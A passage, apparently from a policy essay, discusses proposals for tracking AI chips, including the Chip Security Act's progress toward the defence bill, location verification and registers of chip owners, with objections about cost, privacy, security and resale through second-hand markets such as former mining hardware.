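where d is the share that is missing and n is the number that inspectors check. If 5% of the 12,500 servers had disappeared, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of noticing. This assumes that the owner can't predict which servers inspectors will choose, and that inspectors can recognise the right hardware. CNAS warns that smugglers can easily fool manual inspections.

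### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026 but had a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment in the Super Micro smuggling case, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Act to their defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment.

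Support then grew among congressional leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. The next day, Faisal reported that three export-control bills had won their last approval for inclusion in the defence bill, which had yet to pass.

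The bill has become less demanding since 2025. The original gave companies 180 days to comply. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable", in the text Rehman quotes. The department could also choose "periodic" audits instead of signals from the chips. Rehman objects that these audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare for them.

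The bill appears to cover resale abroad, but it is meant to detect illegal diversion, and a check can find that a chip was not illegally diverted without anyone recording its new owner. If the bill becomes law in this form, it may produce good evidence about which country chips are in but very little about lawful resales.

Chip makers probably already have the technology to check a chip's location. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, though they never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a computing security expert, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain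 the key needed to sign replies. If so, a software update could add location checks to chips Nvidia has already sold, including used ones.

For now, the US government physically tracks some shipments. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) relays a Reuters report that authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation. The devices can reveal where a shipment goes, but only if the government already suspects it.

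Registers of chip owners are further from adoption, and no government appears to run a full one. Grunewald and Aird, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips abroad should report their serial numbers, models, end user and intended location. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* found American precedents for making US companies report transfers, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. This is a serious limitation because a used server's second and third sales could well be between two foreign companies. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, although Convergence Analysis expects US allies to object.

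Better records would at least narrow the current estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, a more than fivefold range.

### Did the authors learn from mining?

None of these proposals seems to have used mining hardware as a model. Grunewald and Aird refer to older reporting rules for high-performance computers, and Convergence Analysis refers to arms export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares its system to the tracking of medicines, legal evidence and satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses nuclear material as its comparison, and it mentions blockchains only as a place to store chips' serial numbers.

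Those precedents mostly involve licensed companies or governments that expect inspections. Mining is a harder test because some of the hardware went from a shop to a mining farm to a stranger on eBay. This makes it a particularly useful comparison for chips that have left the largest companies.

Resale may also have received little attention because it was not the main problem at the time. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers were unlikely to rely on used GPUs, since they could get large numbers only by buying new ones. That was reasonable when the H100 had just come out, but it will be less so if the chips now being bought in huge quantities reach the secondary market around 2030.

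### Objections to tracking

Cost is a weak objection to tracking AI servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", but its preferred system also includes inspections. Reporting sales should also be cheap. If a notice takes $50 of staff time, it adds 0.03% to the price of a $165,000 server. The same notice would have added 9% to the price of a $562 graphics card in October 2022, and about 50% to that of a $99 Antminer in 2026.

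Trade associations also argue that location checks need testing on a global scale before the law requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that this is circular, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. CSET offers a more practical answer, in which companies would first choose their own methods and the government could set a standard after seeing how well they worked.

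Privacy and security are more serious concerns. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chips able to inspect their users' computations would contain a government-mandated security weakness, and perhaps a means of surveillance. A location check needs much less access. CNAS says it would show only a chip's approximate location, and only when the owner agrees to respond, though an owner who refuses could lose future imports. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects even to location checks, and any extra software could contain a flaw that attackers exploit. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia opposes compulsory kill switches and backdoors but accepts software features that users control. None of these security objections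 applies to a paper report of a sale.

Proposals to track chips usually exempt private individuals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only certain chips or large quantities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would probably exempt gaming cards altogether, partly because governments could not recall the ones people already own. This seems sensible, but it would leave a fleet like the one that mined Ethereum untracked, along with the gaming cards that workshops have modified for AI.

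Companies may also want to keep their purchases secret. A register of AI chips would show how much computing power each company had and when it was adding more. If Nvidia ran the system, it could learn which customers were selling their chips and who was buying them. CSET therefore recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the government, run the location servers. The same arrangement could work for ownership records, which the government would not need to publish, though they could still leak. Listed mining companies published monthly figures about their operations for years, so some disclosure is tolerable, but they chose what to reveal, and several later stopped.

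The hardest objection to answer is that sellers may avoid the system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that controls built into chips could create an underground market, and Iran's unlicensed miners show how large one can become. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. This would give sellers a good reason to report a sale, because they would remain liable for whatever the buyer does until they reported it. CNAS adds that the government could stop dealers who break the rules from getting new chips, a threat that should work well on companies that need Nvidia's next generation.

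Neither threat would have much effect on a bankrupt cloud company, which has no money for a fine and no plans to buy more chips. When its hardware is sold, the duty to report would have to fall on whoever takes control of it from the company, usually a lender or a court-appointed administrator, and apply before the servers left the building.
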